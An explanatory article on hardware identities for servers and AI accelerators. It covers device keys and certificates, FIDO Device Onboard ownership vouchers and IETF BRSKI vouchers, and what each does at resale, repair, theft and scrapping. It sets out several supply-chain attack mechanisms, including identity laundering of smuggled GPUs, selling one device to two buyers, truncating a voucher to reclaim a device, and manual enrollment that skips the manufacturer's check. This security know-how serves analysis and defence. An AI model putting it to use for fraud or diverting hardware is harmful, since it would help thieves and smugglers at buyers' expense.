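# Transferring and Reissuing Hardware Identities When Equipment Is Resold or Repaired

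## Hardware identities, and what changes at sale or repair

A hardware identity is a secret key held in a chip, together with the certificate and serial number that let others recognise that particular device. Many servers, network switches and AI accelerators (the processors that train and run AI models, mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) leave the factory with one. Network operators use these identities to decide which machines may connect. Cloud customers use them to check that a rented GPU is genuine before they send it confidential data, and buyers use them to check that the machine they received is the one the manufacturer shipped.

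Manufacturers intend a device's identity to last as long as the hardware, but the device usually changes owners and has some parts replaced in that time. Firms sell servers, leasing companies take them back, and repairers swap boards. Some of the identifying information therefore has to change during the device's life, while the rest has to stay fixed. Changing or keeping the wrong information helps thieves or harms honest buyers.

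### Keys, certificates and attestation

Manufacturers usually give otherwise identical devices a distinguishing number at the factory. According to Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), a white paper from an industry standards body, in many devices this is only a number in flash memory, which a user or an attacker can change or copy. A device therefore can't prove its identity by reporting serial number 12345, because anyone can program another device to report the same number.

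Public-key signatures avoid this problem. The chip signs messages with a private key that never leaves it. Anyone may have the matching public key and use it to check the signatures, but nobody can feasibly derive the private key from it. To test a device, a checker sends it a fresh random number to sign. A valid signature shows that whatever answered can use the private key, and because the number is fresh, an impostor can't reuse a recorded answer. The device key is the private key fixed at manufacture, which normally stays the same for every later owner.

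That test ties the device to a key, but the device's name comes from a certificate, a document in which a signer states that a public key belongs to a particular device. A certificate signed by the manufacturer is called the device certificate, and it usually contains the model, the serial number and the public key. The manufacturer's signing key may have its own certificate, signed with a higher key, and the checker follows this chain up to a key it already trusts. A signer can withdraw, or revoke, a certificate, often by adding it to a list of certificates that checkers should refuse. The main standard for device identity, 802.1AR from the engineering standards body IEEE (2018), does not require suppliers to publish such a list for device certificates, so a stolen device may keep a valid certificate indefinitely.

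A genuine chip can still run doctored firmware, so a small part of the chip, the root of trust, starts first, holds the keys and checks all other firmware. As the device starts, each stage of software computes a hash of the next (a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes) and stores it where later stages cannot rewrite it. The device can then sign a report of these hashes, or measurements. The recipient of this report, called an attestation, compares the measurements with the values the manufacturer has published. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a root of trust on the die of NVIDIA's two recent generations of data-centre GPU, which authenticates the GPU with a key fused into it.

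One machine normally contains several hardware identities. The Trusted Computing Group describes a server whose operating system keeps its secrets in a trusted platform module, or TPM (a security chip that holds keys for the computer), while the disk and network controllers have their own smaller roots of trust. A server with a TPM and eight modern accelerators has at least nine hardware identities, and the parts that hold them can be separated.

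### The four layers

What people loosely call "the identity" of a device is really four things, and a sale or a repair affects each of them differently.

The lowest layer is the device key with its certificate. This layer can be permanent, as in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust to which AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA have contributed. Under its specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), the factory burns a scrambled secret into fuses, which are memory cells that nobody can reset. At each cold start, the hardware unscrambles the secret, derives the device key from it and wipes the unscrambled copy. The key therefore stays the same for every owner, and its certificate expires in the year 9999. If the key leaks, nobody can replace it, and a thief who has extracted it can build a clone that passes every signature test the original passes.

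The second layer is the serial number, printed or stored. There are several of these numbers, and they don't all identify the same object. The manual for NVIDIA's GPU management tool lists a board serial number that matches the printed one, a UUID that appears on no label, a 64-bit identifier for the individual GPU, and the serial number of the chassis that holds the GPU. Several GPUs on one board may share the board number. The chassis number only shows where a GPU is installed, so it stops applying once somebody moves the GPU to another chassis. Technicians still depend on these numbers. Dell's *PowerEdge* support instructions, which use a ten-GPU server as the example, explain how to find the failed card by its serial number or UUID. The number on the card itself is on a sticker, according to NVIDIA (2023), and somebody can move a sticker to another card.

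The third group is the keys and certificates that the current owner installs. The device accepts an owner key as authority, for instance when determining whose firmware to run. An owner's certificate gives the device a name that the owner's systems will recognise.

The fourth layer consists of records outside the device that show who holds it, including the manufacturer's shipping and warranty files, the owner's asset register and the leasing company's ledger. A custody record is a full history of who held a device, when, and what they did to it. This history isn't stored in any chip, and the device can't confirm it with a signature.

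### Manufacturer's identity and owner's identity

The usual names for the first and third layers come from 802.1AR. The device key and device certificate that the supplier installs before delivery are called the Initial Device Identifier, or IDevID. The customer may then add one or more Locally Significant Device Identifiers, or LDevIDs, which have to be unique only within that customer's network. The Trusted Computing Group compares the IDevID to a product's serial plate and an LDevID to a company's asset tag.

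IEEE gives an example of enrollment, the process by which a customer's network recognises and admits a new device. Before issuing an LDevID, the customer's system collects the device's IDevID certificate, information from the person operating the device, and a record from the supplier. The certificate gives the maker, model and serial number. The supplier's record confirms that a device with that serial number went to that operator and was "not diverted". A smuggled accelerator still has a valid IDevID certificate, so only the supplier's record can show that it has been diverted.

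When equipment is sold, the owner's layer should be removed and the manufacturer's layer should stay, and the standard mostly supports this. Its operations for deleting LDevID keys and certificates leave the IDevID alone, even if someone targets it by mistake. Suppliers may add an operation that does delete the IDevID, which IEEE treats as potentially equivalent to decommissioning the device. If an LDevID has its own key, the seller can end the old identity by deleting that key. But an LDevID may instead reuse the device key, an option meant for cheap devices that cannot generate keys. The seller can then delete only the device's copy of the certificate. Other copies may exist, and the buyer gets the key that makes them usable along with the hardware. The seller's own systems have to stop accepting that certificate, or the machine can still log in after it is sold.

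Chip designers have handled the owner's layer in different ways. In OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, the chip generates a new owner identity at each ownership transfer, when the device stops accepting one owner's key and starts accepting another's. A permanent "creator" identity endorses the new one. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* documentation makes an owner who runs a certificate system responsible for keeping a register that matches the two. Caliptra derives its LDevID from the factory secret plus random numbers that the owner burns into spare fuses. These fuses run out, and CHIPS Alliance does not generally expect a second-hand buyer to find all of them free, or even any. If none are free, the chip still works, but the buyer is left with the LDevID key that the first owner had on file and has no defence against anyone who read the fuses during an earlier repair.

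Several parties can also have certificates on one device at the same time. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the BlueField-3 network processor keeps the manufacturer's certificate chain in its first slot and has further slots for customers. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, describes an operator who leases a machine to a tenant, each with their own certificate. The tenant's certificate can cover a key that the chip derives partly from the current configuration. If the configuration changes, the key changes too, and the certificate no longer matches it. The draft calls this deactivation rather than revocation, because restoring the old configuration restores the old key, which the certificate still matches. A tenant who wants to invalidate the certificate permanently has to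 revoke it separately, and the draft does not cover revocation.

### What each event should change

Six events cause most of the problems with hardware identities. A sale changes the owner but not the hardware. At the end of a lease, the legal owner stays the same but control of the equipment changes, and control is what matters for the keys. Under a return merchandise authorization (RMA), a customer sends faulty hardware back for repair or exchange; in an exchange, the customer receives a different device. A board swap replaces part of a machine and keeps the rest. In refurbishment, used equipment is tested, repaired and wiped before resale. The final event is scrapping. The table shows what should happen to each layer for the identity to remain meaningful.

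| Event | Device key and certificate | Serial number | Owner's keys and certificates | Outside record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Stay | Stays | Seller's go, buyer's come in | Add the new holder, keep earlier entries |
| Lease return | Stay | Stays | Lessee's go, lessor's come in | Add date and condition on return |
| RMA exchange | Each part keeps its own | Each part keeps its own | Remove or revoke those on the failed part, enroll the replacement | Link the two parts, mark the failed one as returned |
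| Board swap | Change if the old board held the key, otherwise stay | Machine's number stays, board's number changes | Reissue if the device key changed | Add which board replaced which, and who did the work |
| Refurbishment | Stay, unless the part holding the key is new | Stays | Previous owner's go | Add repairs, tests and the refurbisher's name |
| Scrapping | Destroy the key, revoke the certificate | Retire it, never reuse it | Go | Close the entry but keep it |

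Most of the cells in the first two rows are easy to satisfy. The board swap is harder because the machine is otherwise the same, but anyone testing its key will not recognize it. RMA is awkward because a part that no longer starts cannot carry out a command to delete anything, so its last owner may have to revoke certificates from outside and hope that the repair depot wipes the rest. Every event adds an entry in the last column, and none removes one. This is also the only column where the hardware doesn't force anyone to do the work.

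### A server with eight accelerators

Suppose firm A buys a server with eight accelerators, a common arrangement for AI work. A enrolls the server and all eight accelerators in its own systems. After a year accelerator 5 fails. A's technician finds it by serial number and sends it back under RMA, and the manufacturer ships a replacement. Two years later A sells the server to reseller B, who sells it to firm C.

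C now has a chassis, a TPM, seven original accelerators and one accelerator with a later manufacturing date. Any factory list of the server's parts is wrong at position 5. The manufacturer's shipping record lists A as the recipient of everything, including the replacement, and may not list B or C at all. The depot may have scrapped the original accelerator 5, or it may have repaired and sold it, in which case a fourth firm owns a device that A's register still lists as failed. C can use attestation to verify that all eight accelerators are genuine and run the right firmware, but not that A was entitled to sell them.

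One risk is identity laundering, which means giving diverted, stolen or counterfeit hardware the identity or history of legitimate hardware. Suppose B also has a smuggled accelerator of the same model. B puts it in position 5, sells the real replacement elsewhere, and tells C that the odd part came from an RMA exchange. B does this without breaking any cryptography, because the smuggled part has a real device key and a valid certificate. The only false thing is a line of paperwork that C was half expecting. Someone can also send a worthless part into the returns process under a good serial number and get a good part back, and there are documented cases of such returns fraud.

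The opposite failure is that legitimate equipment becomes unusable or untraceable. If A permanently burned its firmware-signing key into the chips, they will reject C's firmware even if C has good title to the equipment. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes this as the normal result of fixed owner keys, which leave refurbished servers that nobody can securely hand over and RMA devices still tied to their first owner. The article promotes a remedy that the Alliance is building and gives no figures for how much hardware is affected, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the scale of the problem.

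A repair can make a GPU fail attestation even when its owner stays the same. To avoid needless returns, NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by using fuses to permanently disable faulty memory channels. This changes the measurements that the GPU reports, and NVIDIA had to warn customers that several older driver versions did not recognise the change and could cause repaired GPUs to fail attestation. Until a customer installed a newer driver, a properly repaired GPU could produce the same kind of measurement mismatch as a tampered one.

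Preventing one failure tends to cause the other. IEEE suggests that a network can keep out clones by recording the public key of every device it has admitted and refusing to admit the same key twice. Without exceptions, this rule would also reject a legitimate device that its owner had wiped and wanted to enroll again. Similarly, C could check its eight accelerators against the manufacturer's shipping record. This would expose the smuggled part, which the manufacturer never sent to A. But it would also reject the other seven, because the record names A, not C, unless C can document the two sales in between. Ownership vouchers, signed documents that a device can use to verify who is entitled to take control of it, are one attempt to provide that documentation.

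## FIDO ownership vouchers

A FIDO ownership voucher is a signed file that follows a device from seller to seller. Each seller adds the next buyer's public key. When the last buyer switches the device on, the device checks the whole chain of signatures before it accepts that buyer's commands. The rules are in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard PS v2.0 20260402* (2026), a proposed standard from an industry association better known for login standards. (The internet standards body IETF uses "voucher" for something different, an endorsement that the manufacturer's service issues on request.)

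Onboarding means installing the secrets and settings a device needs before its owner's systems can manage it. The FIDO Alliance wrote FIDO Device Onboard (FDO) for small networked devices, but intends version 2.0 to cover any device that must join any computing platform, which would include servers. The manufacturer doesn't need to know who will eventually buy the device. In the usual setup, the person who plugs it in doesn't control whose commands it accepts.

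### From the factory to the buyer

The device arrives at the first step with its device key already installed, and the manufacturer has the matching device certificate. The specification then gives an example procedure, which manufacturers may replace with any other that has the same result:

1. A factory computer sends the device a voucher header. This contains a random 128-bit identifier (the GUID), a description of the model, the manufacturer's public key, a hash of the device's certificate chain, and instructions for finding the owner later.
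2. The device generates a random secret and uses it to compute an HMAC of the header. An HMAC is a short code that depends on both a message and a secret, so only someone with the secret can produce it or check it.
3. The device stores the secret, the GUID, the instructions and a hash of the manufacturer's public key. It sends back the HMAC.
4. The factory computer combines the header, the HMAC and the certificate chain into a voucher with zero entries.

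The HMAC shows whether anyone has reprogrammed the device since the factory made the voucher, because reprogramming gives the device a new secret and the old HMAC no longer matches. Only the device can run this check. A distributor can verify the signatures in the voucher, but can't tell whether a sealed box contains the right device until somebody switches the device on.

The process assumes that the device was first programmed in a safe place. The FIDO Alliance recommends write-once memory where possible, and acknowledges that without it someone may be able to give the device different credentials later. The GUID is not secret and may be printed as a bar code on the box. It can't be the serial number, because a serial number lasts for the device's whole life and outsiders can often guess one from another.

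Suppose firm A's server, from the earlier example, supports FDO. The manufacturer sold it to a distributor, who sold it to a dealer, who sold it to A. Each sale adds one entry to the voucher. To write an entry, the seller needs the voucher, the buyer's public key, and the private key that matches the last public key in the chain. The server stays in its box with the power off, and the seller needs no help from the manufacturer or earlier sellers.

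An entry contains a hash of the previous entry, a hash of the GUID and model description, and the buyer's public key. The seller signs all of it. A's voucher has three entries:

| Entry | Contains a hash of | Adds the public key of | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Header and HMAC | Distributor | Manufacturer |
| 1 | Entry 0 | Dealer | Distributor |
| 2 | Entry 1 | Firm A | Dealer |

A's key is now the last in the chain, which makes it the owner key. Every key in the voucher must be the same type as the manufacturer's so that a chip with limited cryptography can check them all.

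### How the device and its owner find each other

The manufacturer programmed the server before A bought it, so the server doesn't contain A's network address. Instead, it has instructions for reaching a rendezvous server, which stores owners' addresses.

A registers there first, using a protocol called TO0 (Transfer Ownership 0). The rendezvous server sends A a random number. A sends back the number, the voucher and the address of its onboarding service in a message signed with the owner key. The server checks the signatures and stores the address under the device's GUID for an agreed period, which the Alliance imagines will be a day or two, or perhaps a week or two. If the device hasn't appeared before the period ends, A has to register again.

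TO1 is the device's half of the exchange. When switched on, the device sends its GUID to the rendezvous server and signs a random number with its device key. The server checks this signature against the certificate in the voucher and sends back A's signed address. If the server has no address for that GUID, the device keeps trying and works through any other servers on its list.

The rendezvous server can't authorise a transfer and receives no direct report of whether one succeeded. An owner can also do without a public rendezvous server. Version 2.0 requires manufacturers to include a standard local network name in the instructions, so a data centre with no internet connection can run its own.

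### How the device checks the chain

The transfer takes place in TO2, directly between the device and A. The device signs a random number from A with its device key, and A checks the signature against the device certificate. A then sends a message, signed with the owner key, that contains the voucher header, the HMAC, the number of entries and A's public key. (An introductory passage in the specification gives the opposite order, but in the message definitions the device proves its identity first.) The two sides also exchange values from which they compute a shared encryption key.

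The device compares the manufacturer's public key in the header with the hash it stored at the factory. It recomputes the HMAC with its secret and checks the signature on A's message. It then fetches the entries one at a time, so a small device never has to hold the whole voucher. With N entries, and with "+" meaning that two items are joined end to end, the loop is:

```
key  = manufacturer's public key, from the header
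prev = hash(header + HMAC)
info = hash(GUID + model description)

for i = 0 to N-1:
    fetch entry i
    stop unless key verifies the signature on entry i
    stop unless entry i contains info
    stop unless entry i contains prev
    key  = the public key in entry i
    prev = hash(entry i)

stop unless key = the owner key that signed A's message
```

For A's voucher, N is 3. On the first pass, the device verifies entry 0 with the manufacturer's key, then replaces that key with the distributor's. On the second, it verifies entry 1 with the distributor's key and replaces that with the dealer's. On the third, it verifies entry 2 with the dealer's key and replaces that with A's. A's key matches the one that signed A's message, so the device accepts A as its owner.

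A thief who steals the boxed server and a copy of the voucher can write a fourth entry containing a new public key, but can't sign it without A's private key, so the verification loop stops. Deleting entry 1 to hide the sale to the dealer also fails, because the distributor's key can't verify the dealer's signature on entry 2. An entry taken from another device's voucher fails because it has the wrong GUID hash. But if somebody deletes entry 2, the last one, the remaining voucher passes every check, and the dealer is the owner again.

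A also decides whether to trust the device's certificate chain. The Alliance recommends that A check whether the device key has been revoked, since a revoked key cannot be used for FDO. This check could help against stolen equipment if the manufacturer revokes the keys of stolen devices, but the buyer runs the check, and a buyer who knows the goods are stolen can skip it.

Once both sides have passed, A uses the encrypted connection to install its own keys, certificates and software. FDO then goes dormant. It controls who may onboard a device, but doesn't by itself control who may use the hardware. The specification allows FDO to run as an ordinary operating-system service with its keys in a file, and a thief could presumably wipe the disk of a server built that way and install other software.

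### Resale

A prepares for the next sale while taking control of the server. During TO2, A sends the device a new GUID, new rendezvous instructions and A's new public key. The device replaces its stored hash of the manufacturer's key with a hash of A's new key and returns an HMAC of the new header. These changes take effect only if TO2 finishes, so a dropped connection leaves the old credentials in place. The device key, its certificate and the model description don't change.

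A can now create a new voucher with zero entries, in which A's key replaces the manufacturer's. When A sells the server to reseller B, A signs a new entry 0 containing B's key. B then signs entry 1, containing firm C's key. A must also make sure that FDO can be reactivated on the device, and the specification leaves the method to the implementer. When C switches the server on, the same loop runs with two entries, starting from A's key.

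This works only if A keeps the new HMAC and the matching private key for as long as it owns the server. If A never builds the new voucher, nobody can onboard the server through FDO again without first reinitialising it some other way. Some devices may refuse a second onboarding even after returning a valid HMAC.

Large firms could also make their servers harder to resell through their choice of certificate settings, years before considering a sale. Version 2.0 lets a purchasing department keep the owner key and issue certificates that allow local sites, called delegates, to onboard equipment. After onboarding, only the local site has the new credentials, and the firm has to arrange its own way of storing them centrally. If the site's certificate permits neither new credentials nor reuse of the old ones, the device must disable FDO once onboarding succeeds.

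The fallback is to reset the device and give it fresh FDO credentials, as the factory did. This can happen outside the original factory, provided the site is physically secure. If a manufacturer lets any competent workshop reinitialise its devices, honest refurbishers can recover equipment whose owner has lost the voucher, but thieves can use the same procedure. If only the manufacturer can do it, second-hand buyers depend on its willingness to help.

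A chooses what happens to the FDO credentials by sending one of three disposition codes:

| Code | Effect on the device | Who can onboard it next |
|---|---|---|
| 1: resale | New GUID, instructions and root key | A, or a buyer to whom A signs the new voucher |
| 2: credential reuse | Credentials stay as they were | Anyone who can still use the old voucher |
| 3: disable | FDO stays off permanently | Nobody, until someone reinitialises the device outside FDO |

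Credential reuse is convenient for a firm that wipes and redeploys its own machines, because the old voucher keeps working and the firm doesn't have to store a new one. It is risky when a machine moves between firms. The distributor and the dealer may each have kept a copy of the voucher from before they sold the server, ending in their own key. Those copies still work under credential reuse, whereas the resale code makes them stop working when A's onboarding finishes, because the key in their header no longer matches the hash in the device. If A reuses the credential and then sells the server by adding B's key to the old voucher, the distributor, the dealer and A could each try to claim the server the next time it runs FDO. The unchanged GUID would also help them recognise it.

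### Selling one device to two buyers

A seller can sign the same device over to two buyers. The dealer could copy the voucher while it has two entries, then add firm A's key to one copy and firm X's key to the other. Both vouchers would pass every check in the loop. The device was switched off in its box during these sales, so it has no record of how many there were.

The outcome depends on who reaches the device first. Suppose A has the device and X has only the voucher file. If both use the same rendezvous server without delegates, a later registration replaces an earlier one, so X can register after A and redirect the device. When A's technicians switch the device on, it connects to X, accepts X's voucher and gives X control of a machine in A's building. A sees only that the device never connects to its own system.

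If A finishes onboarding first and uses the resale code, X's voucher no longer works, and X can only pursue a complaint against the dealer. A can improve its chances of finishing first by onboarding the server on a closed network with its own rendezvous server, which X can't reach.

*Formal Verification of the FDO Protocol* (Bussa, Sisto and Valenza, 2023) describes a closely related attack. The paper models earlier versions of FDO in ProVerif, a program that looks for logical flaws in a protocol while assuming that its cryptography is unbreakable. The modelled attacker can read, change and replay every message outside the factory. ProVerif proved that neither an outsider nor someone who owns a different genuine device can learn the session key or impersonate either side. The proof failed for a dishonest seller in the supply chain, who can keep the shorter voucher that ends in the seller's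 own key, sell the device, and use the old voucher to claim it back.

The dishonest seller could use this to keep the device from reaching its buyer, or to take full control of it. Selling the device to two buyers exploits the same weakness, although Bussa and colleagues did not model that case. They suggest that a rendezvous server could reject a voucher if it has already seen a longer version. They note that this check doesn't help if the attacker registers first. It wouldn't catch a double sale either, since A's voucher and X's have the same number of entries.

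They also found that an attacker could pose as the device if the buyer didn't already know the manufacturer's public key. They consider this unrealistic, which is probably right for new equipment. But the header of a resale voucher contains the previous owner's key in place of the manufacturer's. Firm C may not already know A's key, so it has to check that the device certificate leads back to the manufacturer.

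The model covered only one manufacturer, one owner, one rendezvous server and three voucher entries, and the attacks remain untested on real FDO software. Version 2.0 has since reordered the messages and added delegates, but the weakness appears to remain, because the verification loop still accepts a voucher with the last entry missing and later registrations still replace earlier ones. Another version of the abstract by Bussa and colleagues mentions that the FIDO Alliance had already reported a similar problem.

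An honest return can create the same conflict. Suppose A sends the server back to the dealer unopened and signs the voucher back to the dealer by adding an entry. The specification allows the dealer to cut the voucher short at the first place where the dealer's key appears. The dealer then sells the server to X. If A kept a copy of its three-entry voucher, that copy still works. The dealer can prevent this by running TO2 and creating a new voucher, which the specification also allows, but that means unpacking the server and switching it on.

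Returns also make double sales harder to prove. Anyone who compares A's voucher with X's can see that the dealer signed two different entries after the same predecessor, but this might be either fraud or a normal sale after a return. FDO has no step for comparing different buyers' vouchers. A shared register, built with public logs for example, could accept only one current successor for each device.

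The other security criticism matters less for resale. Reaz and Wunder's *ASOP* (2024), which proposes a rival protocol, objects to FDO's choice of elliptic curves, but a dishonest seller doesn't need to break any curve. A master's thesis at Paderborn University, *Security Analysis of FIDO Device Onboarding Protocol*, compared Intel's reference software with a commercial product from DEVITY and reported implementation-level security gaps, which would add to the weakness in the design.

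There is little evidence of actual use. According to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard* web page, open-source versions exist in Go, Rust and C, many of them in a Linux Foundation project. The Fedora Project's *FIDO device onboarding glossary* describes manufacturing, rendezvous and owner services, and device credentials stored in either a TPM or ordinary files. A server maker adopting FDO could therefore start from existing software. But the existence of that software doesn't show how many servers leave the factory with vouchers, or whether anyone has resold a server with one.

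### The voucher as a custody record

A voucher is a poor custody record because onboarding the device ends the existing chain of owners. Suppose firm A onboards a server and sells it to B, which then sells it to C. The voucher C receives has A's key in the header and the keys of B and C in the entries. It doesn't show that the manufacturer sold the server to a distributor, or that A bought it from a dealer. If B also onboarded the server, perhaps to test it, A's key is gone as well. A reseller can therefore hide where a device came from by following the normal onboarding procedure.

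A voucher must also have fewer than 256 entries, and the recommended maximum for rendezvous servers is ten. These limits probably matter less than the restart, since few devices change hands ten times without anyone switching them on.

The standard voucher entries don't record dates, places, prices or repairs. They cover the server as one device, so they wouldn't show that somebody had replaced accelerator 5. They also don't establish who legally owns the machine. The FIDO Alliance defines an owner as whoever has the right to run FDO on the device, and notes that this may not be the legal owner. A leasing company and its customer could reasonably disagree about whose key should be in the last entry.

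Some of these gaps are deliberate. The Alliance worries that an attacker who can follow a device from factory to installation could learn what it does and where it might be vulnerable. Sellers may change their signing keys from time to time so that outsiders can't use vouchers to map a supply chain. Owners can register from temporary network addresses. The GUID changes after each normal onboarding, and rendezvous servers can delete old registrations. These measures also make it harder for investigators to trace a diverted server.

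The device key undermines these measures because it stays the same through every sale. Earlier versions of FDO supported an Intel scheme that let a device prove it belonged to a group of genuine devices without revealing which one it was, but version 2.0 drops that scheme. Every owner and rendezvous server that checks a device's signature now receives a permanent identifier, and the Alliance warns that someone could use it to trace later owners. To avoid this, the Alliance suggests either using FDO only once in the device's life and then destroying the device, or using it only where an attacker would learn nothing useful from the identifier, such as on a closed network.

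Somebody who kept old vouchers could use that permanent identifier to piece together part of a device's history. The voucher that ended with A and the one that began with A contain the same device certificate, so they concern the same server. But A chose a new key for the second voucher, and nothing in either file proves that both keys belong to A. To prove that, A would have to use the same key in both vouchers or sign a separate statement connecting the two keys.

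A voucher could include names in several places. Each entry has an optional field for supply-chain information, which the seller signs but FDO does not encrypt. Entries can contain certificates instead of bare keys, and version 2.0 adds an optional way to identify an owner by a name in a certificate. The specification also mentions that a private data structure could identify the firms behind the keys, which would show who signed the voucher, but it treats this as outside its scope. Whoever kept such a list would need to know every key each firm used, including the new ones that owners create during onboarding, and sellers would have to report those keys even when they would rather not.

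## Vouchers the manufacturer must approve

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) chose a design in which the manufacturer keeps a central record. A device in its factory state normally won't join a network until a service run by or for its manufacturer has signed a voucher for the new owner. This kind of voucher is a single statement that the device with a certain serial number should trust a certain certificate. *A Voucher Artifact for Bootstrapping Protocols* (RFC 8366; Watsen, Richardson and colleagues, 2018) defined the format. *Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)* (RFC 8995; Pritikin, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) defined a protocol for obtaining and using a voucher, mainly for the routers and switches of internet providers and large firms.

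### How a device gets its voucher

Suppose firm A buys a network switch to connect its GPU servers. BRSKI involves the switch, A's registrar (the server that controls which devices may join A's network), and the manufacturer's signing service, the MASA (Manufacturer Authorized Signing Authority).

1. The switch finds the registrar through a neighbouring device that has already joined A's network. It presents its device certificate and provisionally accepts the registrar's certificate, which it can't yet check.
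2. The switch sends a request signed with its device key. The request contains its serial number, a fresh random number (the nonce) and a copy of the registrar's certificate.
3. The registrar checks the device certificate and decides whether A wants the switch, perhaps by looking for its serial number in the purchasing records. It then signs a request of its own, encloses the switch's request, and sends both to the MASA. The device certificate normally contains the MASA's address.
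4. The MASA accepts or rejects A's claim. If it accepts, it adds an entry to the switch's log and signs a voucher containing the serial number, the nonce and A's certificate.
5. The registrar can inspect the voucher and decline to use it, but can't edit it without breaking the signature.
6. The switch checks the MASA's signature with a key built into its firmware, then checks the serial number, the nonce and the registrar's certificate. If everything matches, it trusts A's network and can obtain an owner's certificate there.

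In the fourth step, a manufacturer may check each claim against its sales records, or it may sign a voucher for anyone who asks and only log it. Pritikin and colleagues expect the second policy to be common because the manufacturer then doesn't have to track ownership through the supply chain. Under that policy, a voucher is weak evidence that A owns the switch.

The exchange also doesn't require the seller's consent. A FIDO voucher needs the seller's signature, but here B can buy a switch from A, reset it and ask the MASA for a voucher without A signing anything. A thief can do the same unless A has reported the theft or the manufacturer checks who owns the switch.

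### Vouchers with and without a nonce

The nonce ties a voucher to one attempt to join a network, so a voucher from an earlier attempt fails. The drawback is that the registrar has to reach the MASA during each attempt, which may be impossible in a closed data centre or during a disaster.

An owner can instead request a voucher without a nonce before anyone switches the device on. The registrar needs the serial number, usually from a bar code on the packaging or from the supplier, and the MASA must authenticate the registrar before issuing the voucher. Such a voucher may have no expiry date, so A could keep it for years and use it to set up the switch again after a factory reset, even if the manufacturer had closed.

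That becomes a problem when A sells the switch. If A keeps the voucher and can intercept the switch's traffic as it joins B's network, A can take control of the switch. Pritikin and colleagues rely on two defences, neither of which cancels the voucher. The switch accepts vouchers only in its factory state, and B can learn from the log that the voucher exists.

In a draft that will replace the 2018 standard of the same name, Watsen, Richardson and colleagues (2026) recommend short-lived vouchers that the MASA renews on request. After a sale or a theft, the MASA can stop renewing the old owner's voucher. An earlier design let one voucher cover a range of serial numbers, but the working group dropped this because blocking one device would have blocked the others. Renewal works only if the device has a clock that an attacker can't set back. Deb Cooley, one of the IETF's reviewers, argues in the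 draft's review history (2026) that renewal is more work than the draft suggests, because each renewal needs the same care as issuing the first voucher, including a check that the owner still controls the private key.

### Secure Zero Touch Provisioning

Secure Zero Touch Provisioning (SZTP), which the IETF published as RFC 8572 in 2019, lets data-centre operators use these vouchers to transfer a device to its new owner without BRSKI's live exchange. Before the switch arrives, A gets a voucher from the manufacturer and puts it on a server or a USB stick, along with software and settings that A has signed. When the switch starts, it verifies the voucher with the manufacturer's key, then uses A's certificate from the voucher to check the signature on the software and settings. A can set up a hall full of switches this way without contacting the manufacturer that day.

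The IETF aimed SZTP mostly at equipment on customers' premises, such as cable modems, but the procedure also suits racks of identical switches. OpenConfig, a group of network operators, uses the same kind of voucher in Bootz, its protocol for setting up network devices.

If A resells a device to B, B can't use a voucher that A obtained in advance, because it contains A's certificate. B has to ask the manufacturer for another.

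### What a buyer can learn from the log

Each time the MASA issues a voucher it adds an entry to that device's audit log. Suppose A sells the switch to B, B sells it to C, and C's registrar then requests the log. It might look like this:

| Date | Domain ID | Nonce | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7f3a… | Present | Proximity |
| June 2025 | c91e… | None | Verified |
| November 2026 | 20bd… (C's own) | Present | Proximity |

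The domain ID is a short value that identifies the owner's certificate. The assertion gives the MASA's reason for issuing the voucher. "Proximity" in the first row means that the switch signed a request naming the registrar it was connected to, so it was on that network. "Verified" in the second row means that the manufacturer confirmed ownership, but the switch may never have been connected to that owner's network. Because the nonce is missing, this owner may still have a working voucher. A third value, "logged", means that the MASA made only minimal checks.

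C can compare this with what B said about the switch. If B had sold it as new, any entry before the purchase date would be suspicious. A firm can also compare the log with its own records, and might find that one of its switches has joined more networks than the firm knows about. The log contains domain IDs, not names, so C can see that there were two earlier owners but needs A and B to confirm which IDs were theirs. An owner who wants privacy can generate a different ID for every device.

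The log records vouchers, not sales or repairs, so B would not appear in it if B had kept the switch in a warehouse and then sold it. To save space, the MASA may also keep only the latest entry of each type for each owner, with a count of the entries it removed, and in difficult cases may cut the log arbitrarily.

The bigger problem for a buyer is that C normally can't read the log until it has obtained a voucher, which usually means after paying, because the MASA returns a "not found" error to anyone who has never owned the device. B could fetch the log and send C a copy, but the format includes no signature, so B could edit the file first. The MASA may supply the log through an unguessable web link. If that link works without a login, B could pass it to C, who would read the log directly from the manufacturer's server. Pritikin and colleagues don't propose this use, though it would require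 few additions.

Former owners keep their access to the log, so if thieves take A's switch and the MASA issues a voucher to someone else, A can find the new entry. Pritikin and colleagues mention this as a way for an original owner to discover an improper resale.

### Refusing stolen or diverted equipment

If A reports the theft before the thief's registrar requests a voucher, the manufacturer's MASA can refuse the request, and the manufacturer learns the registrar's internet address. FIDO has no equivalent, because the buyer decides whether to check for a revoked device key.

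A manufacturer could treat diverted equipment the same way. Pritikin and colleagues describe refusing vouchers to buyers in the wrong market, based on the registrar's location, sales records or GPS coordinates from the device. They list export controls among the reasons manufacturers separate their markets. They warn that a manufacturer could mistake an ordinary multinational for a grey-market buyer if its registrar and device are in different countries. A smuggler could presumably evade a check on the registrar's location by placing the registrar in a permitted country and the device elsewhere.

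Anyone who holds the device may also be able to avoid the MASA entirely. For the managed networks that BRSKI mainly serves, the standard requires manufacturers to provide at least one manual method of enrolling a device when no manufacturer server is available, such as a button that skips the voucher check once or a command typed at the device's console. Pritikin and colleagues recommend offering such methods only on devices that can also give the network hardware-backed evidence of their condition. This evidence would alert an honest operator, but a thief who runs the network can ignore it. A device enrolled by hand gets no voucher, so the audit log doesn't record the enrolment. Thieves and honest owners can both use these methods, just as both can reinitialise a FIDO device outside the factory.

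### The manufacturer's veto

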